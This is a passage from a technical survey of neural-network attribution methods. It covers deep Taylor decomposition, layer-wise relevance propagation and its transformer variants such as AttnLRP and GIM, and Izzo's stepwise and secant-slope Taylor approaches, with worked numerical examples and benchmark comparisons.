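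### Avoiding the search in deeper layers

The derivation assumed that each neuron's relevance equals its activation. That holds just below a summed output, but in lower layers a neuron's relevance depends on everything above it. The exact function that gives this relevance from the activations below may be unknown or have no convenient root, so Montavon and colleagues replace it with a simpler function, called a relevance model.

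One version of the relevance model is a small ReLU network trained to predict the true relevance. It has a structure for which rules had already been derived. Its attributions are complete except for the error in its predictions, but a large network would need one such model for each neuron.

The other version requires no training. It assumes that Rₖ = cₖaₖ, where cₖ is positive and constant. Multiplying a ReLU by a positive constant gives another ReLU, with weights cₖw and bias cₖθ, which switches off at the same inputs. The constant then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the general rule and cancels:

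cₖwᵢvᵢ / (cₖw₁v₁ + … + cₖwₙvₙ) · Rₖ = wᵢvᵢ / (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) · Rₖ

The single-layer rules apply unchanged at any depth and don't require computing a root point. Applying the z-plus rule produces relevances of the form cⱼaⱼ one layer down. The factor cⱼ is a sum over the neurons k that j feeds, and each term is the positive part of the weight from j to k, times Rₖ, divided by the total positive contribution to k.

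That factor contains activations, so it isn't constant. In the 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues argue that it is nearly constant, because any one activation affects it only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect.

The approximation can be poor in a small network. Suppose x₁ in the two-neuron example is itself a hidden activation. Its relevance of 1.2 is 0.4 times its value of 3, so the approximation gives a relevance of 0.8 at x₁ = 2 and 0.4 at x₁ = 1. Recomputing the relevance with the z-plus rule gives 0.5 and 0. The approximation should be better in wide layers, where each activation makes up less of the sums. But this reasoning is about changing one activation, and moving the layer below to a root point changes many at once.

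Sixt and Landgraf argue that the factor can't be constant over all inputs, since a different input can produce a totally different output. They allow that it may be roughly constant if the root point is close enough that the network's gradient doesn't change. If the root point is farther away, the error is easy to overlook, because the factor has cancelled out of the rule and the attributions add up to the output however wrong the assumption is.

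### The link to layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced before deep Taylor decomposition, also passes relevance backwards and preserves the total. Its rules were largely heuristic, and Montavon and colleagues wanted to give them a mathematical basis. They did so for at least one rule, LRP-α1β0, which is identical to the z-plus rule when inputs are non-negative. LRP-α1β0 gives positive contributions a weight of 1 and negative contributions a weight of 0. A related rule, LRP-α2β1, doubles the relevance that follows positive contributions and subtracts a share that follows negative ones.

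The simplest LRP rule, LRP-0, uses x̃ = 0 as its reference point and assigns input i the term wᵢxᵢ. In the example neuron, these terms are 3, 2 and −2, which add up to 3, and the bias contributes the remaining −1. Applying the rule at every neuron of a ReLU network gives the same result as gradient times input, so LRP includes the method that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on.

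Montavon and colleagues also ran the training-free method on two large image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet. They used the z-plus rule everywhere except in the first layer, where they used the rule for pixels. These networks have positive biases, which the theory excludes, so they treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that absorbs some relevance. They skipped the normalisation layers. The deep Taylor heatmaps covered the objects well and varied little between the two networks. LRP needed different parameters in each setting, but its heatmaps were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left explaining that advantage to future work.

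### When one step is exact

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. Within a region, the same ReLUs stay on and the gradient is constant, so the network computes a linear function plus a constant. A first-order Taylor step between two points in the same region is therefore exact, whichever point the derivative is taken at, and this is the precise form of Izzo's exemption for the ReLU.

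Gradient times input takes a step from the zero input, which is often in a different region. In the two-neuron example, the gradient at x = (3, 1, 2) is (0, 5, 0), so the method gives 5 to x₂ and nothing to the other inputs, although the output is 3. The difference of −2 is the sum of the two biases.

Without biases there is no such difference, because the output scales with the input: f(tx) = t·f(x) for every t ≥ 0. As Montavon and colleagues note in the 2017 tutorial, points arbitrarily close to zero then lie in the same linear region as x. Differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to t at t = 1 gives

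Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ = f(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input attributions, so these attributions are complete. The max(x₁, x₂) network is an example, and it also shows that attributions can jump between neighbouring regions even when the step is exact.

Sigmoid and tanh units have no linear regions, so Izzo's objection applies to them in full. The sigmoid, or logistic function, also has no exact root because its output never reaches zero.

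The closer the output at an approximate root is to zero, the less of the output's increase a first-order step accounts for. In the logistic example, suppose we accept a point as a root once the output has fallen from 0.982 to 0.01. The weighted sum there is −4.6 and the slope is 0.0099, so one step from there to the input accounts for 0.085 of an increase of 0.972. With a stricter limit of 0.001, the step accounts for only 0.011, because the root is further into the flat part of the curve.

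Bach and colleagues subtract 0.5 from probabilities, which creates an exact root at a weighted sum of 0, but a step from there overshoots by 107%, as calculated earlier. The tanh function passes through zero without a shift, with a slope of 1. For a weighted sum of 4, one step from that root gives 4, but the true output is 0.999.

LRP still runs on such networks. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues state LRP's rules for any positive, increasing activation function, and the fractions add up to 1 whatever the function's shape. But they derive the connection with Taylor's theorem only for ReLUs with biases of zero or less. For a sigmoid network, a complete heatmap from LRP isn't evidence that a first-order expansion fits. Izzo tries to restore the connection with a stepwise variant that splits the step.

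### Too many valid root points

Reviews of LRP had cited its basis in deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust it. Sixt and Landgraf examined that basis for ReLU networks and concluded that it cannot justify trusting LRP.

They first proved that working neuron by neuron does not avoid the limits of linear regions. A root point for a layer's relevance must lie in the same linear region as the layer's actual input, with regions defined by all the remaining layers up to the output. This is because a neuron's relevance depends on the gradients above it, which change at region boundaries. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the permitted area around an input can be tiny.

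Their next result concerns root points that stay fixed when the layer's input changes slightly. If this holds in every layer, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to

gradient at x × (x − x̃)

plus the relevance at the root point. With a root at zero that has no relevance, this is gradient times input. One can see why from a single activation a. Its relevance is g·(a − ã), where g is the gradient from above. To expand this relevance in the layer below, one differentiates it with respect to a, and if ã is fixed, the result is g. Each layer therefore passes on the ordinary gradient, with all the noise that the neuron-by-neuron approach was meant to avoid.

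If the root point moves with the input, the derivative becomes g·(1 − ã′), where ã′ is the rate at which the root moves. A root that is always a/2 would halve the relevance gradient, and one that stays a fixed distance below a would reduce it to zero. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation because it puts no limits on ã′.

The same freedom exists within a single neuron, because setting vᵢ = sᵢ/wᵢ in the general rule gives input i any chosen share sᵢ of the relevance. In the three-input example, the direction (0, 0, −1) assigns all the relevance to x₃, the only input that lowers the activation. The resulting root point, (3, 1, 4), lies on the bend, contains no negative values and differs from x in one input, and the expansion is exact. This root meets the formal requirements as well as any in the table.

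In practice nobody picks directions that way. The z-plus rule, for instance, is fixed in advance and applies equally to every neuron, so the result doesn't prove that heatmaps from a particular rule are wrong. But their connection with Taylor's theorem is no evidence that they are right, because a bad heatmap could have the same connection.

Smooth activation functions have no linear regions to leave, so any root point would be formally allowed, though an accurate expansion might need many higher-order terms. Sixt and Landgraf show that repeating the expansion creates another difficulty, because a layer's relevance already contains a first derivative. Expanding it in the layer below therefore requires a second derivative, and a network with n layers leads to derivatives of order n. These extra terms are zero within a linear region of a ReLU network, but not in the sigmoid networks that concern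 Izzo, and it is unclear how long chains of them behave.

### Do the root points stay in the region?

The standard rules include no check that their root points stay in the right region. Sixt and Landgraf therefore computed the points explicitly for a network with 10 inputs and three 10-unit linear layers, each followed by ReLUs. The weights were random and the biases zero or negative, as the original method recommends. They generated 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1 and tested LRP-0, the gamma rule with γ = 1, the w-squared rule and the z-plus rule.

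For each root point, they compared the network's gradient there with its gradient at the input. This test is lenient because points in the same linear region must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can as well. If the theory's conditions held, every root point would pass, but some failed under each of the four rules. Under the gamma rule, only 38.70% passed.

They also checked whether the root points changed the network's output, which a reference point should do to explain that output. For the gamma rule, 13.85% of the root points produced exactly the same output as the original input.

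The network was small and untrained. Sixt and Landgraf justify this by saying that one counterexample disproves a general claim, which is fair. They also expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions. But the percentages don't carry over to trained networks, and the test didn't measure how much the attributions would change if the root points were valid.

Valid root points would not be enough either. In the two-neuron example, both z-plus root points lie on the edge of the input's own linear region, so the conditions for an exact step hold. But x₁ receives a positive relevance of 1.2, even though removing it would raise the output.

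### Heatmaps that do not depend on the answer

Before this theoretical work, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) had tested deep Taylor decomposition, LRP and six other methods that send modified signals backwards through a network. Every method except DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, produced heatmaps that did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. Those layers distinguish between the classes, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on them can't show why the network chose one class over another.

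With the z-plus rule, this happens because the rule passes on only positive shares of relevance. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first sends 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, while the second sends 30% and 70%. After four such layers, relevance is split 43:57 to the nearest percent, whichever neuron it started from. The starting point then has almost no influence on the split, and the usual rescaling of heatmaps for display removes any difference in their totals.

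Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), whose work Sixt and Landgraf re-examined, defended LRP-α1β0. Arras and colleagues had tested explanation methods on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. Because the scenes are artificial, researchers know exactly which pixels belong to the object in question. LRP-α1β0 highlighted these objects particularly well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the problem found in 2020 might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

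Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network on CLEVR and reached 93.47% accuracy, close to the 93.3% that Arras and colleagues had reported. They computed 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer, compared them with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same category, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and found no visible change. When they kept the correct answer but changed the question, the heatmaps highlighted different objects, and far more pixels changed from one extreme of the scale to the other.

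They traced the difference to the network's structure. The image part of the network produces an 8 × 8 grid of features, and a later part processes all 4,096 ordered pairs of grid positions. The network attaches an encoding of the question to every pair before the layers that compute the answer. Because the image and question parts are trained together, features that match the question produce stronger activations. The z-plus rule follows strong activations, so it finds the relevant object without using the layers that compute the answer.

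Both sets of results can therefore be correct. LRP-α1β0 located the object that the question was about, which helps check whether the network used the right part of the image. But its heatmap would have been the same if someone had altered the final layers to answer "sphere" for every cube. Comparing the heatmap with known object pixels could not reveal this change, because the right and wrong answers concern the same object.

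A useful test of a heatmap has to check both that it changes with the answer and that it highlights evidence for that answer. Change alone isn't enough, because random noise would also change every time.

### How people choose the rules

With no principle for choosing root points, users choose rules mostly by experience. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues recommends the z-plus rule as the default for hidden layers and a first-layer rule that depends on the type of input. It suggests LRP-α2β1 if the heatmap is too diffuse or the user needs to see evidence against the prediction. That rule worked well on CaffeNet, but LRP-α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

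If neither is satisfactory, they suggest trying more rules and comparing them by pixel-flipping, which removes the most relevant pixels first and measures how quickly the network's output falls. They caution that the result depends partly on how the pixels are removed. They also advise adapting the network to the method by keeping biases at zero or below and using few fully connected layers, where LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons.

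Sixt and Landgraf describe a 2019 overview of LRP that recommended combining LRP-0, the gamma rule and the epsilon rule (LRP-0 with a small number added to the denominator) within one network. It also recommended asking what kind of explanation people would find easiest to understand. That may help with presenting results, but it cannot establish whether a heatmap is accurate.

A method from 2020 uses the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers, which process small patches of the image, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers above them. Its heatmaps change with the class, but Sixt and Landgraf object that the change is coarse because the z-plus rule still produces a fixed pattern within the convolutional layers. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid, the choice of class can only strengthen or weaken the pattern in each of 64 areas.

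LRP can also be numerically unstable. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) identify division by small values as the main drawback of current LRP methods and propose a new definition of relevance to overcome it. For example, if x₃ in the example neuron rises to 4.9 and the bias changes from −1 to 1, the contributions of 3, 2 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, and the activation is 1.1. The z rule divides each contribution by 0.1 and multiplies it by 1.1, which gives attributions of 33, 22 and −53.9. These still add up to 1.1.

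This cannot happen under the z rule when biases are zero or negative, because the contributions to an active neuron then add up to at least its activation. For networks with positive biases, one can add a small number to the denominator. Adding 0.5 shrinks the attributions to 5.5, 3.7 and −9.0, but they add up to only 0.18, so the more stable result is no longer complete.

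## Link functions with several inputs: products, softmax and normalisation

The link functions discussed so far take a single number, the weighted sum. If the slope is wrong, every attribution within the unit is wrong by the same factor, so the inputs' shares stay correct. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also use functions with several inputs. These functions multiply activations together, divide vectors by their own size, or turn scores into weights with softmax. For them, a single Taylor step can get the shares wrong as well as the total, even within a single operation.

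### Products

The product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ rises from 0 to 12 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 4). The derivative with respect to each variable is the value of the other, so both derivatives are zero at the baseline, and a first-order step from there attributes nothing to either variable. At (3, 4), the derivatives are 4 and 3, so gradient times input attributes 12 to each variable. The total is 24, twice the output.

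Each 12 correctly measures the drop in output from setting one input to zero while holding the other fixed. Setting both to zero also lowers the output by only 12, so adding the two effects counts the product twice.

Euler's theorem gives the general pattern. Suppose that multiplying all the inputs by a positive number t multiplies the output by tᵏ. Then

Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ = k · f(x)

A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, so gradient times input is complete for it. A product of two inputs has k = 2, and a product of three has k = 3.

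Halving the attributions corrects them when the product stands alone, but networks add products to other terms. For f = x₁x₂ + x₃ at (2, 2, 3), the output is 7 and gradient times input gives (4, 4, 3). Splitting the product equally between x₁ and x₂ gives (2, 2, 3), which moves x₃ from last to first. Scaling the gradient-times-input attributions to sum to 7 would leave x₃ last.

A baseline other than zero also changes the shares. From a baseline of (1, 1) to an input of (3, 4), the product rises by 11. The slopes at the baseline give attributions of 2 and 3, so x₁ gets 40% of their sum. The slopes at the input give 8 and 9, so x₁ gets 47%.

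Transformers multiply activations together in several places. In an attention layer, each token's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies a token's query by the key of each token it can attend to, which gives a score for each key. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Many models also have gated layers, which multiply one set of activations by another so that the second can switch off the first.

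The same input often feeds both factors of a product. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an input of 3 that produces a query of 12 and a key of 15. The score is their product, 180, but gradient times input gives 360.

### Normalisation

Transformers repeatedly normalise their vectors, which keeps the activations at a steady size. Root-mean-square normalisation divides each entry by the root mean square of all n entries:

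yᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n)

LayerNorm, an older version, subtracts the mean and then divides by the standard deviation. In practice, both add a small constant under the square root to avoid division by zero.

Doubling the input doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same. Therefore k = 0, and by Euler's theorem the gradient-times-input attributions add up to zero, whatever the output is.

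For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is √12.5, or 3.536, and the first output is 3/3.536 = 0.849. Its derivatives are

- for x₁: (1/3.536) × (1 − 9/25) = 0.181
- for x₂: −(1/3.536) × 12/25 = −0.136

Multiplying by the inputs gives attributions of +0.543 and −0.543. They cancel exactly, so the whole output of 0.849 is missing from the total.

The negative sign for x₂ is reasonable, because setting x₂ to zero would raise the first output to 1.414. But the step doesn't capture that there would be no output without x₁.

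The total relevance is not quite zero when the small constant in LayerNorm is included. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that a fraction c/(c + v) of the relevance remains after a LayerNorm, where c is the constant and v is the variance of the entries. For a typical constant of 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, this fraction is about one millionth.

Relevance can still reach earlier layers through the connections that bypass a normalisation layer. But language models usually normalise again just before the output layer, and no connection bypasses that step. The attributions of the final vector's entries therefore sum to almost zero, however confident the prediction is.

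### Softmax

For scores a₁, …, aₙ, the softmax weights are

sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

Raising a score raises its own weight and lowers the others. The derivative of sⱼ is sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) with respect to its own score and −sⱼsₖ with respect to any other score aₖ. Multiplying each derivative by its score and adding the results gives the first-order expansion

sⱼ = sⱼ(aⱼ − ā) + cⱼ

where ā is the average score, weighted by the softmax weights, and cⱼ is a leftover constant.

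The constant is the sum of 1/n and the remainder of the Taylor step. Every weight is 1/n when all the scores are zero, so that part cannot be attributed to the scores. A softmax of two scores is the logistic function of their difference, so scores of 4 and 0 reproduce the logistic example. The first-order terms account for 0.071 of the first weight, the weight at zero scores for 0.5 and the remainder for 0.411.

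If one score dominates, its weight is close to 1 and all the derivatives are close to zero. With scores of 8 and 0, the first weight is 0.9997, and the first-order terms account for only 0.003 of its rise of almost 0.5.

The shares are even less reliable, because adding the same number to every score changes the attributions but leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Scores of 4 and 0 give attributions of 0.071 and 0 for the first weight. Scores of 104 and 100 give the same weight but attributions of 1.84 and −1.77.

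The gradient can also be close to zero when no single score dominates. Suppose a token attends to three positions with scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.991. Setting the first score to zero lowers the output by only 0.009, because most of its weight moves to the second position, which has the same value. Setting both high scores to zero lowers it by 0.324. Gradient times input attributes 0.018 to each high score, for a total of 0.036, about a ninth of their joint effect.

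Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They show that the gradient of a network's output z with respect to a score is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where gₖ is the output's derivative with respect to attention weight k. If all the positions with substantial weight contribute alike, the differences are close to zero and so is the gradient. In their tests on language models, they found between 65 and 1,200 cases per input on average, depending on the model and the dataset.

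### Holding part of the function constant

Several fixes are as fast as a single backward pass and change only how relevance passes through the difficult functions. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) studied pre-transformer image classifiers that divided each neuron's activation by a number that grew with the squared activations of its neighbours.

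"Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers" compares the actual input with a reference point where only the neuron itself is active. The derivatives with respect to the neighbours are zero at that reference point, so using them would give the neighbours no relevance. The paper therefore takes the derivatives at the actual input, which lets neighbours that suppress the neuron receive negative relevance. As an alternative, it treats the normalisation as a constant, so the neuron keeps all its relevance.

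Both treatments also work for the first output of the (3, 4) example, where the correct total is 0.849:

| Treatment | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Reference point (3, 0), slope at (3, 4) | 1.414 | −0.543 | 0.871 |
| Divisor held constant | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |

Expanding from (3, 0) gives a total within 3% of the correct one and an effect for x₂ close to the true value of −0.566. Holding the divisor constant gives the exact total but doesn't show that x₂ suppresses the output.

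Binder and colleagues tested the two treatments by pixel-flipping, replacing pixels with noise. A smaller area under the score curve means a better pixel ranking. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the Taylor treatment reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 under one LRP rule and from 56.13 to 53.82 under another. On ImageNet and MIT Places, which have larger images, it helped considerably under the settings that already worked best, but made little difference or worsened the ranking under the others.

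Ali and colleagues treat the LayerNorm divisors and attention weights in transformers as constants, then run ordinary gradient times input. An attention layer with fixed weights is a weighted sum of its inputs, so a single first-order Taylor step is exact. The change takes a few lines of code and slightly reduces the computation in the backward pass.

Attention layers break completeness. If the scores and inputs are centred on zero, gradient times input adds a surplus equal to twice the covariance between the scores and the token vectors, multiplied by the gradient from the layer above. The covariance is seldom zero, because the layer computes the scores from those same vectors. The factor of two arises because each score is a product of a query and a key.

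In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient-times-input attributions was almost anticorrelated with the model's output. When the attention weights and normalisation divisors were treated as constants, the sum followed the output closely, with small deviations that Ali and colleagues attribute to biases.

To test the rankings, they started from blank tokens, restored the real tokens in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose, with a higher score for a faster rise. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, gradient times input scored 0.847. Fixing only the attention weights raised the score to 0.855, fixing only the divisors raised it to 0.907, and fixing both raised it to 0.908. On the longer IMDB reviews, fixing only the attention weights lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911, while fixing both raised it to 0.939.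 Most of the benefit came from fixing the normalisation divisors, where the one-step total had collapsed.

The drawback of fixing the attention weights is that all the relevance goes through the values and none through the queries and keys. If a word matters only because it directs attention to another word, the attribution doesn't show its role.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that the early implementation applied no LRP rule to the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. It used their local slopes instead, which brings back the errors of a single first-order step through a curved link function.

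### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate rule for each type of operation and applies them in one backward pass, so that relevance also reaches the queries and keys.

An activation function with one input and one output passes on all its relevance. In a product of N factors, each factor receives 1/N of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues derive this by expanding at the input, which assigns the whole product to every factor, and then dividing the remainder equally. For 3 × 4, each factor is first assigned 12. These sum to 24, so the remainder is 12 − 24 = −12, and each factor ends up with 12 − 6 = 6. The Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, gives the same result for a zero baseline.

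For softmax, they use the first-order terms from the expansion above. If Rⱼ is the relevance of weight j, score i receives

aᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

and the constant absorbs the rest. They defend this loss on the grounds that softmax has a non-zero output even when every score is zero. When one score dominates, the constant absorbs nearly everything. The values still carry relevance back to the tokens, but they receive only half of what enters the attention layer.

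Earlier LRP methods forced softmax to conserve relevance, either by spreading the constant equally over the scores or by passing each weight's relevance straight to its score. Both approaches can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next rule then divides by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues tried both on the language model LLaMA 2-7b as it answered a question about how high a 1922 expedition had climbed on Mount Everest. The relevances reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵ and the heatmap looked like random noise, whereas with AttnLRP the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

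For normalisation, AttnLRP passes each entry's relevance through unchanged, much as Ali and colleagues do. Achtibat and colleagues present this rule as a consequence of deep Taylor decomposition with a root point at zero. But the first-order expansion at zero is very inaccurate. With a constant of 10⁻⁶ under the square root, the slope there is 1,000, so for the vector (3, 4) the expansion predicts a first output of 3,000 instead of 0.849. The rule works only because it assigns the remainder, the difference between these two values, to the same entry.

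Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on four models. For the image classifier ViT-B-16 and for LLaMA 2-7b, they replaced inputs in order of relevance, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two curves. For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, which answered questions about a passage from the SQuAD v2 dataset, they counted how often the most relevant token belonged to the correct answer. Higher is better in every column:

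| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
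| Fixed attention weights and divisors | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP had the best or joint-best score in all five columns. On images, however, it also used the gamma rule in the classifier's linear layers, while the older method with fixed attention weights did not. When Achtibat and colleagues added the gamma rule to the older method, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, almost level with AttnLRP. Most of the improvement on images therefore came from the gamma rule rather than from the handling of softmax, and they recommend skipping softmax in vision models when speed matters.

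The gap is largest for Mixtral, which contains many more products and softmax functions because it uses gated layers and a routing network that selects which parts of the model process each token. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this gap to their rules for these operations.

### Comparisons since 2024

With more than two factors, the equal split gives attributions that depend on how the network groups the multiplications, even though the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets half of 24 and the other two factors share the rest, so the attributions are (6, 6, 12). If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are (12, 6, 6).

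This problem affects ordinary attention less, because softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order. Some models leave out softmax, so the multiplications can be done in either order. You et al. trained a small model of this kind on handwritten digits and found that the two orders gave different attributions.

They also compared AttnLRP with the older method, which fixes the attention weights, on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews. They judged both methods by how well they agreed with leave-one-out, the change in output when one removes a single token. The older method agreed better, although AttnLRP does better on tests that remove or insert many tokens in order. The advantage of fixed weights came mainly from the middle and late layers, and AttnLRP's product rule could be more helpful in earlier ones.

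You et al. attribute the difference partly to the softmax step, which gives little signal when several scores are large and similar. However, leave-one-out is a questionable standard in that situation because when two tokens carry the same information, it can miss both.

For some models, the choice between AttnLRP's rules and fixed attention weights hardly matters. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies LRP to transformers trained on gene activity in cells. LRP gave the most faithful attributions on every architecture tested. AttnLRP's rules scored higher than fixed attention weights in two of three comparisons (1.283 against 1.198, and 5.140 against 4.948) and lower in the third (0.945 against 1.085). In another model, STATE, swapping one set of rules for the other barely changed the ranking of genes, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946. *Playing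 the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, another recent method that holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed.

Edin and colleagues combine the two approaches in Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) and add a correction for self-repair. GIM holds the normalisation divisors fixed and halves the gradient at each product. For softmax, it recomputes the weights at a higher temperature during the backward pass by dividing the scores by 2 before applying softmax. This flattens the weights, so positions with different values count for more and the gradient no longer cancels.

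In the example with scores of 4, 4 and 0, the weight of the third position rises from 0.009 to 0.063, and the gradient for each of the first two scores rises from 0.0045 to 0.015. Their combined attribution rises from 0.036 to 0.119, which is better but still well short of the joint effect of 0.324.

GIM was tested on seven language models and six text datasets. One measure, comprehensiveness, is higher when removing the top-ranked tokens changes the prediction more. For the smallest LLaMA model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gradient times input scored 0.18, Integrated Gradients 0.20, AttnLRP 0.66 and GIM 0.69. GIM's lead over the simpler methods was usually large, but its lead over AttnLRP was small, and AttnLRP scored higher in several cases.

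In the same BoolQ test, removing the softmax change lowered GIM's score the least, from 0.69 to 0.68. Removing the halving of products lowered it to 0.45, and removing the fixed divisors lowered it to 0.36. The fixed divisors did not always help, because removing them raised comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets for the larger of two Qwen models. Edin and colleagues also chose the temperature using two of the six datasets, which slightly favours GIM in the comparison.

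Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is a crude correction. It assumes that both factors depend fully on the component, but a component may influence the query much more than the key. They also point out that the joint effect is not always the right target. If an input change would alter only one of two redundant scores, the small individual effect is correct and GIM's larger estimate is wrong. It is hard to know which scores a change will reach in a deep network, so GIM assumes that it reaches all of them.

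## Repeated steps and secant slopes within each neuron

A link function with a single input doesn't need special rules like those for products and softmax. Izzo, building on Denk and Finkel's advice for logit models, proposed covering the distance in many short steps and recomputing the slope at each.

### Many small steps through one unit

Izzo's Algorithm 1 explains a single unit, y = G(b·x), as follows:

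1. Find a starting point x₀ where the output has a chosen value a, such as the lowest value of G. If several points qualify, use the one nearest to x.
2. Lay a grid of equally spaced points on the straight line from x₀ to x.
3. At each grid point, multiply the slope of G by each input's weight and by the small distance that the input moves. Add up these products for each input.
4. Compare the total with the model's prediction, and use a finer grid if the difference is too large.

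For a classifier, the starting output a can be the decision threshold, and the contributions then explain why the output lies above or below it. Izzo also divides a among the inputs in proportion to their weights, so that the contributions add up to the whole output. A researcher who only wants to explain the difference from the starting point can skip this division.

In the logistic example, let the starting point be (0, 0) and use four steps, so that the weighted sum rises by 1 in each. The estimated rise in each step then equals the slope:

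| Weighted sum | Slope at start of step | Slope at midpoint | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2350 | 0.2311 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.1966 | 0.1491 | 0.1497 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.1050 | 0.0701 | 0.0718 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.0452 | 0.0285 | 0.0294 |
| Total | 0.597 | 0.483 | 0.482 |

Using the slope at the start of each of the four steps gives a total that is 24% too high, compared with 107% for a single step. Using the slope at each midpoint brings the total within 0.2%. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of the start-of-step method, which would take about 670 steps to match four midpoint steps. Izzo's formula doesn't specify where in each step to take the slope, although this choice can matter more than the number of steps.

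x₁ moves by 0.25 and x₂ by 0.75 in every step, so x₂ always gets three quarters of the rise. The midpoint version attributes 0.121 to x₁ and 0.362 to x₂.

### Where the steps lead

For a single unit, one can work out the result of infinitely many steps without taking any. With N steps, input i moves by (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)/N each time, so its contribution is

bᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × the average of the N slopes

As N grows, this average approaches the average slope of G between the two weighted sums. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average slope multiplied by the distance equals the total rise. The contribution of input i is therefore

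bᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × [G(b·x) − G(b·x₀)] / (b·x − b·x₀)

The fraction is the secant slope, the slope of the straight line through two points on the curve. In the example it is 0.4820/4 = 0.1205, so x₁ gets 0.1205 and x₂ gets 0.3615, which add up to the true rise. The calculation needs only two values of G, so Izzo's grid is unnecessary for a single unit.

The secant slope also has the right sign when the link function falls before it rises. For G(u) = u² and a weighted sum that goes from −1 to 3, the secant slope is 8/4 = 2, whereas the derivative at the start is −2. With a ReLU, the secant slope gives the correct change in output for a step across the bend, where the derivative at either end would be wrong.

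Bazen and colleagues had already found this shortcut in econometrics, and their exact decomposition uses the same secant slope. By the mean value theorem, the curve's slope equals the secant slope somewhere between the two points. In the logistic example this happens at a weighted sum of about 1.81, so a single first-order step using the derivative there would have been exact. But finding that point requires the secant slope, so Bazen and colleagues calculate the slope directly. In a logit model it lies between 0 and 0.25, the steepest slope of the logistic curve.

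The formula was applied to French school leavers. Those with immigrant parents took an expected 15.2 months longer to find a permanent job. Differences in education and local unemployment accounted for about 2 of those months, and a single scalar was enough to divide them among the variables.

The shortcut fails when the function depends on more than one weighted sum, because each input can then have a different average slope. For that case Bazen and colleagues prove a more general formula:

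contribution of input j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × the average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the straight line from x′ to x

They needed it for a wage model that applied curved transformations to both earnings and work experience. The same problem arises in a neural network with several hidden units, and Integrated Gradients uses the same formula.

### Izzo's algorithm for deep networks

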